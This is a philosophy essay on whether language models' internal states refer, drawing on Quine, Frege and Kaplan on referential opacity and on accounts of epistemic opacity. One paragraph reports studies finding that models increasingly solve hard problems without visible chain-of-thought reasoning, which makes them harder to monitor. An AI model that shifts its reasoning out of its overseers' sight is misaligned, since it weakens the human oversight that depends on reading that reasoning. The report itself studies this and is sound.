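# Do the internal states of language models refer? What Quine's and Kaplan's accounts of opacity show

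## Two meanings of "opaque", and what lies between a model's input and output

Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing it stands for. The name "Venus", for example, refers to a planet. In most sentences, replacing "Venus" with another name for the same planet doesn't change whether the sentence is true, because its truth depends on the planet. In some sentences the replacement can change this, and the American philosophers W. V. Quine (1908–2000) and David Kaplan (born 1933) gave influential accounts of why. Quine called the positions in a sentence where such a replacement can change its truth "referentially opaque".

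A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes long lists of numbers between its input and its output, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether those lists refer to anything, are about anything, or amount to understanding. Quine and Kaplan developed their accounts for human speech and belief, decades before such models existed, so applying the accounts to models needs its own defence. This is also easy to get wrong, because people call the models themselves "opaque" and mean something different by the word.

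### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model receives the unfinished sentence "Hegel believed that nine is greater than" as a series of tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "nine" usually gets its own token, while a rarer name like "Hegel" may be split into two, "He" and "gel". Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, an ordered list of often thousands of numbers, and the model starts by looking up the vectors for the tokens in the sentence. At this point "nine" has the same vector here as it would in a text about a baseball team or in the phrase "cloud nine".

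The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer revises each vector using a mechanism called attention. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes attention as computing, for every token, a weighted combination of information from the other tokens, where the weights reflect relevance in context. Suppose that at some layer the weights for "nine" are 0.5 on "nine" itself, 0.3 on "believed" and 0.2 on "that" (invented numbers). The layer multiplies the information from each of these tokens by its weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to revise the vector for "nine". A real layer uses many such sets of weights in parallel, and different sets can track different relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject or between a pronoun and its noun.

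In models that generate text, the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for "nine" can therefore reflect that a belief report has begun, but it cannot depend on the word "than" three places later.

An internal state is the vector that a model computes for a token at some layer. There is one for every token at every layer, so this seven-word fragment, at eight tokens, yields about eight hundred unlabeled states in a model with a hundred layers. The picture of a single pass through the layers is slightly too simple for the newest systems. According to draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a "looped" transformer, which sends the vectors through the same layers more than once. Looping produces more states, but each is still a vector computed for a token at some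 layer.

After its last layer, the model turns the final vector for the last token, "than", into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This is the probability that the token comes next given all the earlier ones, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The token "five" might get 0.2 and "eight" 0.15, with the rest spread over thousands of others. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

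Training sets the numbers, called weights or parameters, that govern all these steps. These are distinct from the attention weights above, which the model computes afresh for each text. Developers run the model over a body of text, often trillions of words long, and at each position score the probability it gave to the token that came next. The score is usually a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. An optimization algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across millions or billions of examples. Researchers often convert the average penalty to perplexity, which is easier to interpret. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.2 would have a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing blindly among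 five equally likely tokens.

Pretraining scores only the model's predictions. Developers don't specify what its internal states should contain, and any structure in those states arose because it improved the predictions or as a by-product of something that did. After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system does nothing except predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. Anyone who reasons this way overlooks the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped the system for a full description of what it does. Millière and Buckner are right that the inference fails, but its failure is no evidence that a model's internal states refer.

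Models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought. People can read these steps as ordinary text, but models depend on them less than they used to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a written chain, so better prediction goes along with more computation in the vectors. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese press report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while earlier models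 had reached problems that take about 6 minutes.

### What people cannot follow, and what a word's position does

People who call a model a "black box" are complaining about epistemic opacity, which means that people cannot follow how a system works by inspecting it. The standard definition comes from the philosopher of science Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. Which elements are relevant depends on the process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential epistemic opacity, for cases where the agent's own nature makes such complete knowledge impossible. His examples are computer simulations, whose calculations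 are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

Both definitions are relative to an agent, and the weaker one is also relative to a time. San Pedro concludes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, since a process can be less opaque to one person than to another, or less opaque to the same person next year. Humphreys was writing about simulations. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the notion to current language models and observes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time. Schliesser adds that a running copy of a model seems unable to survey its own machinery in real time either.

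Anders Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general it produces a given output from a given input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its parameters arose from the training data. A doctor could explain a diagnosis by pointing to the patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, which corresponds to explaining inference, or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms, which corresponds to explaining training.

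Søgaard then considers five possible causes of opacity: the size of networks, their use of continuous values, their nonlinearity, the lack of assigned meaning in their inner nodes, and their incremental training on small batches of data. He tests each by adding it to a model that is easy to follow, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), and asking whether the model remains easy to follow.

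Size alone can make a model inference-opaque. Nobody can hold a tree with a million nested conditions in mind, even if each condition is simple. Yet size does not make a model training-opaque, because in a classifier built from plain frequency counts one can still work out any single parameter from the data, however many others there are. Incremental training, by contrast, can make even a network with two parameters training-opaque. This happens if the parameters were adjusted on thousands of examples in a random order that nobody recorded, unless the algorithm guarantees the same result in any order. But incremental training does not affect inference-opacity, as Søgaard argues. A network's random starting parameters could happen to match those that another network reached after long training. The two networks would be identical, and so equally hard to read, although one of them had never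 seen any data.

The test relies on intuitions about what "seems" transparent, and Søgaard grants that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity. Still, the result makes language models much less mysterious. We can print out every multiplication inside one, but there are too many for a person to follow.

Referential opacity is a property of a position in a sentence and does not depend on how many steps anyone can follow. A position is referentially opaque when replacing a name there with another name for the same thing can change the sentence from true to false. For example, "Cicero" and "Tully" are two names for one Roman. "Cicero was an orator" stays true if "Tully" replaces "Cicero", but "Mary believes that Cicero was an orator" may become false if Mary has never heard the name "Tully".

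Epistemic and referential opacity can each occur without the other. (The examples apply Humphreys's and Quine's notions side by side, which neither of them did.) Suppose a three-line program counts the letters in a name and prints the sentence "'Cicero' has six letters". Every step is easy to check, so the process is not epistemically opaque. But the position inside the inner quotation marks is referentially opaque, because replacing "Cicero" with "Tully", another name for the same man, makes the sentence false. Now suppose one of Humphreys's simulations, a model of the solar system too large for anyone to check by hand, prints "Venus will be closer to the Earth in June than in May". The process is epistemically opaque, but the position of "Venus" is not referentially opaque, because replacing "Venus" with "the second planet from the Sun" doesn't change whether the sentence is true.

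So we cannot tell whether a model's vectors refer just from how well people can read them.

### Reference, aboutness and understanding

"Does the model mean anything?" combines several questions. One concerns intentionality, the property of being about something, which has little to do with intending to act. A thought can have intentionality without referring to anything. A child's thought about Father Christmas, for example, is about him, though there is nobody for it to refer to. Philosophers also distinguish original from derived intentionality. The word "Venus" on a star chart has derived intentionality because it is about a planet only through people's use of the chart. A person's thought about Venus seems to have original intentionality, since it doesn't seem to need anyone else to make it about the planet. Millière and Buckner survey several positions, including Emma Borg's view that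 a model's outputs carry content inherited from the community of speakers while the model itself lacks original intentionality.

Understanding is harder to define. Roughly, to understand an expression is to grasp what it means, which takes more than producing it in the right places. How much more is disputed. Some require only reliable competence in using and responding to words, while others also require an inner life behind that competence. Millière and Buckner warn that authors in different disciplines use the word "understanding" differently and so risk talking past one another. But the star chart shows that a word can refer even when the object it is written on understands nothing.

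Meaning itself can be divided into inferential and referential semantics. Inferential semantics concerns how expressions relate to one another, for instance that "nine is greater than five" rules out "five is greater than nine". Referential semantics concerns how expressions relate to things in the world, such as how "cat" relates to cats. Someone who has read a lot about pangolins but could not pick one out at the zoo has a strong grasp of the word's inferential meaning and a weak grasp of its referential meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models may have meaning of the inferential sort. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists, and that its meaning must come from how it relates to other concepts.

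The boundary between inference and reference is less clear than the pangolin example suggests. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes inferentialists who count perceptions as inputs to language and deliberate actions as outputs from it. On that view, inferential rules already cover pointing and saying "this is a cat", so much of what looked like reference counts as inference.

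*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts the literature into five standard positions, which differ on whether models have semantics, which kind they have, and what gives it to them. One position is that models have only syntax, the arrangement of symbols. Another is that they have inferential but not referential semantics, and a third is that they have both.

This sorting assumes that the inferential kind can exist without the referential kind. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) deny this in *Why machines do not understand*. They argue that in people, relations between words arise from using words about reality, so the inferential kind grows out of the referential. In machines, they argue, what is called inferential semantics is just syntax. They note that automated theorem provers handle logical formulas correctly, yet nobody credits the provers with understanding them.

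The theorem prover is a good example of correct inference without understanding. The larger conclusion depends on their premise that a written sentence keeps only a syntactic trace of what its author intended. Those who think text carries more about the world than that have no reason to accept the conclusion. Their case against machine understanding also relies on will and consciousness, which they hold no machine can have. A reader could accept all of that and still ask whether a state inside the machine refers to anything, as the word on the star chart does.

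That last question is about the internal state, not the printed word. When a model prints "nine", the word may well refer to the number, because people have used it that way for centuries. The vectors that led to the word have no such public use, so something else must connect any of them to the number nine.

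## Quine, Frege and Kaplan on words that seem not to refer

In some sentences, the printed word "nine" doesn't seem to refer to the number nine. Someone could argue from this that the vector a language model computes for "nine" must fail to refer for the same reason. Neither Quine nor Kaplan made that argument, and whether it could work depends on why words seem not to refer in the sentences they studied.

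### The substitution test

*Notes on Existence and Necessity* (Quine 1943) starts from the principle that replacing a name with another name for the same thing doesn't change a sentence's truth value, because whatever holds of the thing holds of it under any name. The principle has exceptions, and Quine uses them to classify occurrences of names. A name occurs purely designatively (his later term was "purely referentially") when it serves only to pick out its object. If replacing it with another name for that object changes the truth value, whether the sentence is true depends on more than the object.

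Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, runs this substitution test on "nine" and "the number of planets". The accepted count was then nine, so the two expressions stood for the same number. The count fell to eight in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union reclassified Pluto. In 1943 Quine had allowed for a change by calling the identity true "so far as we know at the moment", though he was thinking of the discovery of another planet. With the 1968 count, the test gives these results.

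| Sentence type | With "nine" | With "the number of planets" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nine is greater than five. (True) | The number of planets is greater than five. (True) |
| Quoted | "Nine is greater than five" is a truth of arithmetic. (True) | "The number of planets is greater than five" is a truth of arithmetic. (False) |
| Modal | It is necessary that nine is greater than five. (True) | It is necessary that the number of planets is greater than five. (False) |
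| Belief | Hegel believed that nine is greater than five. (True) | Hegel believed that the number of planets is greater than five. (False) |

The quoted sentence becomes false because the size of the solar system is a matter for astronomy. The modal sentence, which concerns what must be so, becomes false because the solar system could have formed with four planets. For the belief sentence, Kaplan relies on the joke that Hegel had "proved" there were five planets. The joke is unfair to Hegel, who knew of at least seven, but the example would work as well with anyone who had miscounted the planets.

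A second inference fails in the same places. Logicians normally allow the step from "Socrates is mortal" to "Something is mortal", written ∃x (x is mortal). They call this existential generalization, and it works because whatever is true of a named object is true of something. It takes us from the plain sentence about nine to the truth that something is greater than five. But from the quoted sentence we get "There is something x such that 'x is greater than five' is a truth of arithmetic", which is useless because the "x" inside the quotation marks is just a letter of the alphabet, with no connection to the "something" outside.

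In the modal case, the result reads like good English: "There is something which is necessarily greater than seven." But Quine asks which number this could be. Nine ought to qualify, since nine is necessarily greater than seven. But nine is the number of planets, and the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven. The truth value depends on which name we use for the number, and "something" doesn't name anything. Quine concluded that the sentence is meaningless. He did not object to "Necessarily, something is greater than seven", where "something" stays inside the scope of "necessarily".

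So substitution and generalization fail for the same reason. Both depend on the sentence attributing a property to a thing, however anyone refers to it. Quine still called generalization into belief and wish sentences "a dubious business" in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), though he also saw why people want it. Witold may wish that there were a president and only want a certain form of government, but if there is someone whom he wishes to be president, he has a candidate.

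The two tests don't always agree. Nobody infers from "There is no such thing as Pegasus" that there is something which there is no such thing as. Generalization fails here because "Pegasus" names nothing, so there is also no second name of the same object to use in the substitution test. Scales (1977), in *From Purity to Reference*, argued from a Russellian view of truth that the tests are not equivalent, and that generalization is the right one for deciding whether an occurrence refers. The tests give the same verdicts for "nine", so the choice between them matters little here.

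### Three kinds of occurrence

Kaplan opens his paper with "Nine is greater than five" and "Canines are larger than felines". In the first sentence, "nine" stands for its usual object, passes both tests and contributes to the meaning of the whole. Kaplan calls this a "vulgar" occurrence, meaning an ordinary one. In "canines", the occurrence is accidental, because the letters n-i-n-e are just part of the word's spelling and don't stand for a number.

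Kaplan calls the occurrences of "nine" in the quoted, modal and belief sentences intermediate, since they fit neither description. "Nine" fails both tests in these sentences, yet its meaning seems to matter. A German translation of the sentence about Hegel has to include "neun", while a translation of the sentence about canines will contain "Hunde" and no number word.

Intermediate occurrences are awkward for logic, whose rules apply to ordinary occurrences and can ignore accidental ones. Kaplan considers two ways to eliminate the category. We could treat intermediate occurrences as accidental, a view he attributes to Quine, or as ordinary, as Frege did.

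If these occurrences are accidental, then "believed that nine is greater than five" is one long predicate that is true of Hegel, and "nine" contributes no more to its meaning than it does to the meaning of "canines". Both failures then follow. Nobody expects to replace "nine" with "the number of planets" in "canines", where the result would be "cathe number of planetss".

On this view, sentences lose their connections with one another. "Hegel believes that nine is greater than five" and "Hegel believes that nine is greater than four" would contain two unrelated predicates. Some remarks also make sense only if a term is read as standing outside the belief. Kaplan borrows an example from Bertrand Russell, in which a man tells a yacht owner, "I thought that your yacht was longer than it is." The man means that the yacht has a certain length and that he had thought it was longer than that, not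 that he had thought the yacht was longer than itself.

Quine could handle such remarks with another form of sentence, "Nine is such that Hegel believed it to be greater than five". Here "nine" stands outside the belief and passes the substitution test. But if "nine" is not a working part of the original belief sentence, we cannot derive the new form from it, so Quine had to introduce the form from scratch. Kaplan objects that each such form then needs its own proof that it makes sense. The yacht example gives good reason to accept the form for belief, but there is no such example for quotation. "Nine is such that writing it before 'is greater than five' produces a theorem" is confused, because people write numerals, not numbers.

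### Frege's reference shift

The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) held that there are no intermediate occurrences. As Kaplan reads him, anyone who runs the substitution test assumes that a word refers to the same thing wherever it occurs, but in everyday speech it often doesn't. Kaplan's example is the remark that F.D.R. ran for office many times but that "F.D.R. ran on television only once." The first "F.D.R." refers to President Franklin D. Roosevelt, and the second refers to a television show named after him.

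If someone replaces the second "F.D.R." with "the thirty-second president of the United States", the result is false or absurd, so the occurrence fails the substitution test. The replacement was the wrong one, because the word refers here to the show rather than to its usual object. "The show called 'F.D.R.'" would have worked. Kaplan imagines a "fanatical mono-denotationalist", convinced that every name has only one reference, who concludes instead that "ran on television only once" is an opaque context.

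Frege also explained belief sentences by an ambiguity, but a subtler one. He distinguished an expression's reference from its sense, which is roughly the way it presents its object. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. On his view, "nine" in "Hegel believed that nine is greater than five" refers to its usual sense instead of the number. "The number of planets" has a different sense, so the two expressions don't refer to the same thing in this position, and exchanging them doesn't test the principle that co-referring terms are exchangeable. Robertson points out in a note to *Are Modal Contexts Opaque?* that this principle can never fail on Frege's view, so a definition of opacity that Frege could accept has to mention what terms customarily refer to.

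Kaplan takes Frege's general claim to be only that words in such contexts don't have their usual reference. He warns against reducing it to the slogan that they refer to their senses, because what they refer to has to be worked out for each kind of context. He suggests first asking what the whole phrase refers to and then working back to the parts, on the principle that the reference of a compound depends on the reference of its parts. A phrase in quotation marks refers to the quoted expression, so each word inside the marks refers to itself. This makes generalization possible again. There is an expression α such that ⌜α is greater than five⌝ is a truth of arithmetic, where the corner marks stand for the sentence we get by putting the expression in place of "α". "Nine" is one such expression and "six" is another.

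What remains is to connect these shifted references with the number nine itself. For this Kaplan uses a relation of denotation, written Δ, and a relation of belief, written B:

∃α [Δ(α, nine) & Hegel B ⌜α is greater than five⌝]

The formula means that some expression denotes nine, and Hegel believed the sentence formed by putting that expression before "is greater than five". It can replace "Nine is such that Hegel believed it to be greater than five" without requiring a new form of sentence. But it is too permissive, because any expression that happens to denote nine counts. Kaplan then restricted which expressions count, using Quine's story of a man named Ralph who suspects a stranger, Ortcutt, of spying.

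### How well the portrait fits Quine

Kaplan admits that identifying Quine with the accidental view is "slightly inaccurate", and that he does it mainly for dramatic impact. His evidence is that Quine had proposed treating a quotation as a single word and "believes that nine is greater than five" as a simple predicate. Quine had also compared non-referential occurrences of names with "mary" in "summary" and "can" in "canary", which readers pass over without trouble. In a note, Kaplan adds that this description captures a tendency of Quine's, but that his overall views were not so simple.

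The portrait is accurate for sentences containing quotations and nearly accurate for sentences about necessity. In his 1943 paper, Quine compares replacing a name inside quotation marks with replacing "cat" in "cattle". He explains "necessarily" as a way of calling the sentence that follows it analytic, meaning true by virtue of the meanings of its words. He concludes that "Necessarily, nine is greater than seven" contains "nine is greater than seven" only in the "irregular or accidental sense" in which a quotation contains a sentence.

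This account of Quine's view is wrong about belief, at least for 1943. Quine considers rewriting "Philip believes that Tegucigalpa is in Nicaragua" as a relation between Philip and a quoted sentence, but says that belief need not be analysed this way. He insists only that names in belief sentences do not occur *purely* designatively.

Another of Quine's examples shows why the adverb is important. The painter Barbarelli was known as Giorgione, "Big George". "Giorgione was so-called because of his size" is true, but replacing "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli" makes it false. Quine still says that the sentence is about a man and not merely about his name. He expands it to "Giorgione was called 'Giorgione' because of his size", where the first "Giorgione" designates the painter and the second, in quotation marks, does not. The original sentence uses a single "Giorgione" both to designate the painter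 and to mention his name.

In later work Quine made a similar allowance for sentences about searching. He granted that "The commissioner is looking for the chairman of the hospital board" has far more to do with the chairman than a quotation of the name "Tully" has to do with Tully. He chose the phrase "not purely referential" to cover both cases without distinguishing them, and sometimes dropped "purely" for brevity. A reader who takes the shorter wording literally will conclude that words that fail the test refer to nothing, but Quine's considered view was weaker.

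### "Shabby explanation"

At the end of the paper, Kaplan compares the two strategies as explanations. Frege keeps the general laws of logic and attributes the odd results to a mistake about what the words refer to. The view Kaplan associates with Quine adds "a huge and unobvious class" of exceptions to the rules. Kaplan calls this "shabby explanation, if explanation at all."

The history of astronomy shows why Frege's strategy is attractive. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's laws rather than exempting the planet from them. They looked for an unknown planet that might be pulling on it, and found Neptune. But Mercury strayed too, and Vulcan, the planet astronomers proposed to explain its path, did not exist. This time the law needed replacing. Frege's strategy also saves a law by adding objects, which he calls senses, so it is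 only as good as the case for senses.

A follower of Quine can reply that to use senses in an explanation, we need a criterion of synonymy to tell us when two expressions have the same sense. Quine wrote in 1943 that such a definition "has perhaps never even been sketched". He had similar doubts about attributes, such as the attribute of exceeding nine. The only criterion he knew was that two formulas determine the same attribute if they are logically equivalent. By that criterion, the attribute of exceeding nine differs from the attribute of exceeding the number of planets, even though nine is the number of planets. But then "nine" fails the substitution test inside the phrase "the attribute of exceeding nine", so we cannot use attributes to explain opacity away. A Fregean can say that "nine" shifts its reference in that phrase as well. This is consistent, but it again relies on the notion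 that Quine found obscure.

Kaplan grants that the status of senses is less settled than that of expressions, and advises anyone who hasn't found the right objects to keep looking. For most of the paper he lets the sentence inside a belief report refer to itself, since nobody doubts that sentences exist. But it is hard to see how beliefs could be relations to sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example of a Czech who believes that Superman can fly but speaks no English, and may never have heard of the language, let alone hold beliefs about one of its sentences. Conversely, a reliable friend could tell the Czech that "Superman can fly" is a true English sentence without explaining what "fly" means. Kaplan himself concludes that expressions are inadequate, because people also believe that a song went a certain way when they can express this only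 by singing it.

So we understand expressions well, but they give the wrong results. Senses would give the right results if anyone could say exactly what they were. Kaplan's complaint also assumes that Quine was offering an explanation, but Quine describes the effect of his 1943 paper as "rather to raise questions than to answer them". The substitution test can show where ordinary inferences are safe without a theory of why they fail elsewhere. But it doesn't show what "nine" contributes to a belief sentence, and Kaplan is right that calling the context opaque doesn't explain this either.

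### What a failed substitution does not show

By the time Kaplan published "Opacity" in 1986, he had given up the Fregean assumptions of his earlier paper and had a more direct objection to Quine. As Robertson sets it out, Quine's argument about necessity is that modal contexts are opaque and generalizing into an opaque context is incoherent, so generalizing into modal contexts is incoherent. Kaplan accepted that substitution fails in modal contexts but denied that this makes generalizing into them incoherent.

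Suppose that replacing "nine" with "the number of planets" turns a truth into a falsehood. If both expressions had contributed only the number, the truth value could not have changed, so at least one of them contributed something more, such as a way of describing the number. But it doesn't follow that every expression in that place would contribute something more, since a pronoun or a variable might contribute only the number.

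Salmon's analysis in *Three Perspectives on Quantifying In* differs somewhat from Kaplan's. He locates the gap in a principle he calls Quine's Lemma. Let φ(x) be a formula with a blank marked by a variable, such as "x is greater than five", and let φ(β) be the sentence we get by filling the blank with the term β. According to the lemma, if φ(x) makes sense, then φ(β) is true exactly when the object β stands for satisfies φ(x).

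If the lemma held for belief sentences, Quine would be right. Salmon's example is Ralph and the spy, but the sentence about Hegel works equally well. Let φ(x) be "Hegel believed that x is greater than five". Replacing x with "nine" gives a truth and replacing it with "the number of planets" gives a falsehood, so by the lemma the same number, nine, both satisfies φ(x) and does not satisfy it. We would have to conclude that φ(x) makes no sense.

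Logicians can prove the lemma for languages that lack words like "believes". They show that it holds for the simplest sentences, and that it still holds when longer sentences are built from these with "not", "and" or "something". This works because the truth of the longer sentences depends only on which things satisfy their parts. The proof does not extend to belief sentences, whose truth depends on more than that. "The number of planets is greater than five" is true, and "x is greater than five" is true when x is nine, but we can't infer from either fact what Hegel believed. Salmon adds that the lemma is false for belief sentences if descriptions like "the number of planets" count as terms that stand for objects. Nine can satisfy "Hegel believed that x is greater than five" even though "Hegel believed that the number of planets is greater than five" is false.

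This answer requires an account of what it means for the number itself to satisfy the formula, and Russell's notion of a singular proposition provides one. A singular proposition is about a thing because it contains the thing itself rather than a description of it. When the value of x is nine, "Hegel believed that x is greater than five" is true if Hegel believed the singular proposition that nine is greater than five. In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan describes variables with assigned values as "paradigms" of directly referential terms, and gives an example from modal logic. To judge a sentence of the form "Something is F but is not necessarily F", we must take an object as the value of x and ask whether the singular proposition that x is F, about that object, is necessary.

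The Giorgione example supports the same conclusion without appealing to singular propositions. On Quine's reading, the name in "Giorgione was so-called because of his size" has a second, non-designative role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes this. On its reading, the name simply refers to the painter, and the word "so" refers back to whichever name comes before it. Replacing "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli" therefore changes what "so" refers to, and the substitution fails even though the name refers normally. I find this account cleaner because it needs only a word that refers back to explain the failure.

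Critics have attacked both Quine's argument and Kaplan's answer to it. Some, including Arthur Smullyan in the 1940s and later Stephen Neale, deny that the planets example shows opacity at all. They rely on Russell's theory of descriptions, on which "the number of planets" is not a name. "Nine is the number of planets" then means that exactly one number is the count of the planets and that nine is that number. Since this is not an identity between two names, the example does not replace one name with another name for the same thing.

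Robertson replies that Quine meant analytic necessity, and that names alone are enough to cause the trouble there, since "Cicero is Cicero" is analytic and "Cicero is Tully" arguably is not. Robertson also argues that opacity should be defined by its role in Quine's argument, so that any compelling criticism must address the premise about generalizing into opaque contexts. Kaplan attacked that premise, but Robertson considers his rebuttal flawed too, and argues this in a separate manuscript.

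Kaplan's own 1968 paper raises a difficulty for his answer. He objected there to announcing that a form of sentence expresses a property of numbers and obeys the usual rules without saying which property it is. "Opacity" rebuts an argument that no such property could exist, but we still need to say what the property is for each context. This is hard if "necessarily" means "is analytic", because sentences are analytic and a number is not a word in a sentence. It is easier for belief, because people plainly have beliefs about particular things, as the remark about the yacht shows.

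Salmon accepts Kaplan's diagnosis, including singular propositions, but thinks the diagnosis leaves out how anyone comes to believe such a proposition. King George IV believed of Walter Scott himself that he wrote *Rob Roy*, and the king did so by believing that the author of *Waverley*, whoever that was, had also written *Rob Roy*. But not every accurate description gives a thinker a belief about the person it fits. Kaplan proposed an account of what makes the difference in his 1968 paper, and Salmon argues that this part of the paper is worth keeping.

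## Kaplan's conditions for having a particular person in mind

The sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" may mean only that Ralph believes there are spies, or that he suspects a particular person. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, Quine calls the general belief "notional" and the suspicion "relational", because only the suspicion relates Ralph to a particular person. It is harder to say what it takes for Ralph to be related to someone in this way.

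### Ralph and Ortcutt

In Quine's story, Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat several times in questionable circumstances and suspects he is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a gray-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt, but Ralph doesn't know this. Quine asks whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy.

If Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy, he believes it while sincerely saying "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy." We could avoid this by reporting only that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man at the beach is one. But both descriptions are then in referentially opaque positions, and Quine thinks that neither report connects Ralph with any man.

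Quine's solution was to treat relational belief as a relation between Ralph, the attribute of being a spy, and Ortcutt. In "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy", Ortcutt's name stands outside the opaque part, like "nine" in "Nine is such that Hegel believed it to be greater than five". Exportation moves a name out in this way. It leads from "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" to "Ralph believes the man in the brown hat to be a spy", and from there to "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy." In 1956 Quine thought that exportation was valid in general.

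Exporting "the man seen at the beach" gives a second result, that Ralph believes Ortcutt not to be a spy. Quine denied that this makes Ralph inconsistent, and Kaplan's first analysis of relational belief shows why:

∃α [Δ(α, Ortcutt) & Ralph B ⌜α is a spy⌝]

Δ and B stand for denotation and belief, as in the formula about Hegel and nine. The expression "the man in the brown hat" makes this formula true, and "the man seen at the beach" makes the matching formula with "is not a spy" true. Ralph doesn't contradict himself, because he holds the two beliefs under different descriptions.

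### The shortest spy

The same formula also makes relational belief far too easy. Suppose Ralph believes that there are finitely many spies and that no two of them are the same height. He can conclude that the shortest spy is a spy. Suppose also that the shortest spy is in fact a woman in Lisbon whom Ralph has never heard of. "The shortest spy" denotes her, so by exportation Ralph believes her to be a spy, and there is therefore someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Kaplan remarks that relational belief was supposed to be a fact that would interest the FBI, but Ralph's belief about the shortest spy would not.

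The problem remains even if some spies are the same height. No two people can be born at exactly the same time and place, so we could order everyone by time and place of birth and call the first spy in that order "the least spy". Ralph's belief can also be nontrivial. He might think that all members of the American Communist Party are spies, though he knows none of them, and conclude that the shortest member is a spy.

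An invalid inference can still have a true conclusion. In the teaching notes *Kaplan*, Cohen (2008) imagines that Ralph suspects a man he saw on the number 72 bus of being a spy, and that the man happens to be the shortest spy. Ralph then does believe the shortest spy to be a spy, but he believes it because of what he saw on the bus.

Kaplan first repairs the analysis for numbers by allowing only "standard names", whose denotation follows from the rules of the language alone. Anyone who knows German knows which number "Neun" names, but they may also need some astronomy to know which number "die Zahl der Planeten" names. So Kaplan lets us export "nine" but not "the number of planets". People can't have standard names, because any person might never have existed, and the name would then have had nothing to denote.

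For beliefs about people, Kaplan locates the fault in the relation Δ, which connects an expression with an object and does not involve Ralph. Every speaker of English can form the phrase "the shortest spy", so the first analysis lets every speaker have beliefs about the same people. Kaplan therefore looks for a relation between a name, a person and the particular thinker who uses the name.

### What pictures show about names

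Kaplan develops this relation by comparing names with pictures. Whom a picture is *of* depends on the causal chain that produced it, not on whom it resembles. A portrait's causal chain includes the painter as well as the sitter, so Kaplan adds that the person must serve as the picture's object, as the sitter does. Vividness is mostly a matter of detail. A clear, life-size, full-face picture is vivid, and a faded one of a cloaked man's back is not.

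Each of these features can occur without the other two, as these adaptations of Kaplan's examples show.

| Picture | Resembles someone | Is of someone | Is vivid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rough sketch of how the typical man will look in a million years, which happens to match a living man | Yes | No | No |
| A blurred copy of a copy of a portrait of Julius Caesar, which no longer looks like anyone | No | Yes | No |
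| A police artist's detailed drawing of Santa Claus, based on a poem | No | No | Yes |

A drawing of Santa Claus doesn't become a picture of the people who later dress up to match it, even though it resembles them. Similarly, a good portrait of one twin resembles both, and only its history settles which twin it is of. Kaplan used pictures as an analogy for names in a person's mind. But a photograph has a history and a resemblance even though it has no mind, so we can ask about both features in other things that may have no mind, including a language model's vectors.

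For names, among which Kaplan includes descriptions, denotation takes the place of resemblance. A name's descriptive content determines whom it denotes, while whom it is a name *of* depends on how its user acquired it. Ralph may have learned the name "John Smith" from one John Smith and Fred from another. Kaplan credits the American philosopher Saul Kripke with drawing his attention to such causal links.

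A vivid name is the collection of images, names and partial descriptions that Ralph uses to bring someone to mind. Whether a name is vivid depends only on Ralph's current state of mind, so he could have a vivid name for a person who never existed. Kaplan compares the bearers of vivid names to the main characters in an "inner story" made up of all the sentences Ralph believes. If Ralph doesn't believe in Santa Claus, no name for Santa Claus is vivid for him, however colourful it is. But Ralph needn't have met the person or be able to find them. A scholar may be better acquainted with Julius Caesar than with a neighbour, and the police often can't locate people they know well.

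With these notions, Kaplan defines what it is for a name α to represent a person x to Ralph, written R(α, x, Ralph). This holds if and only if:

1. α denotes x,
2. α is a name of x for Ralph, and
3. α is sufficiently vivid.

"Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" then becomes:

∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) & Ralph B ⌜α is a spy⌝]

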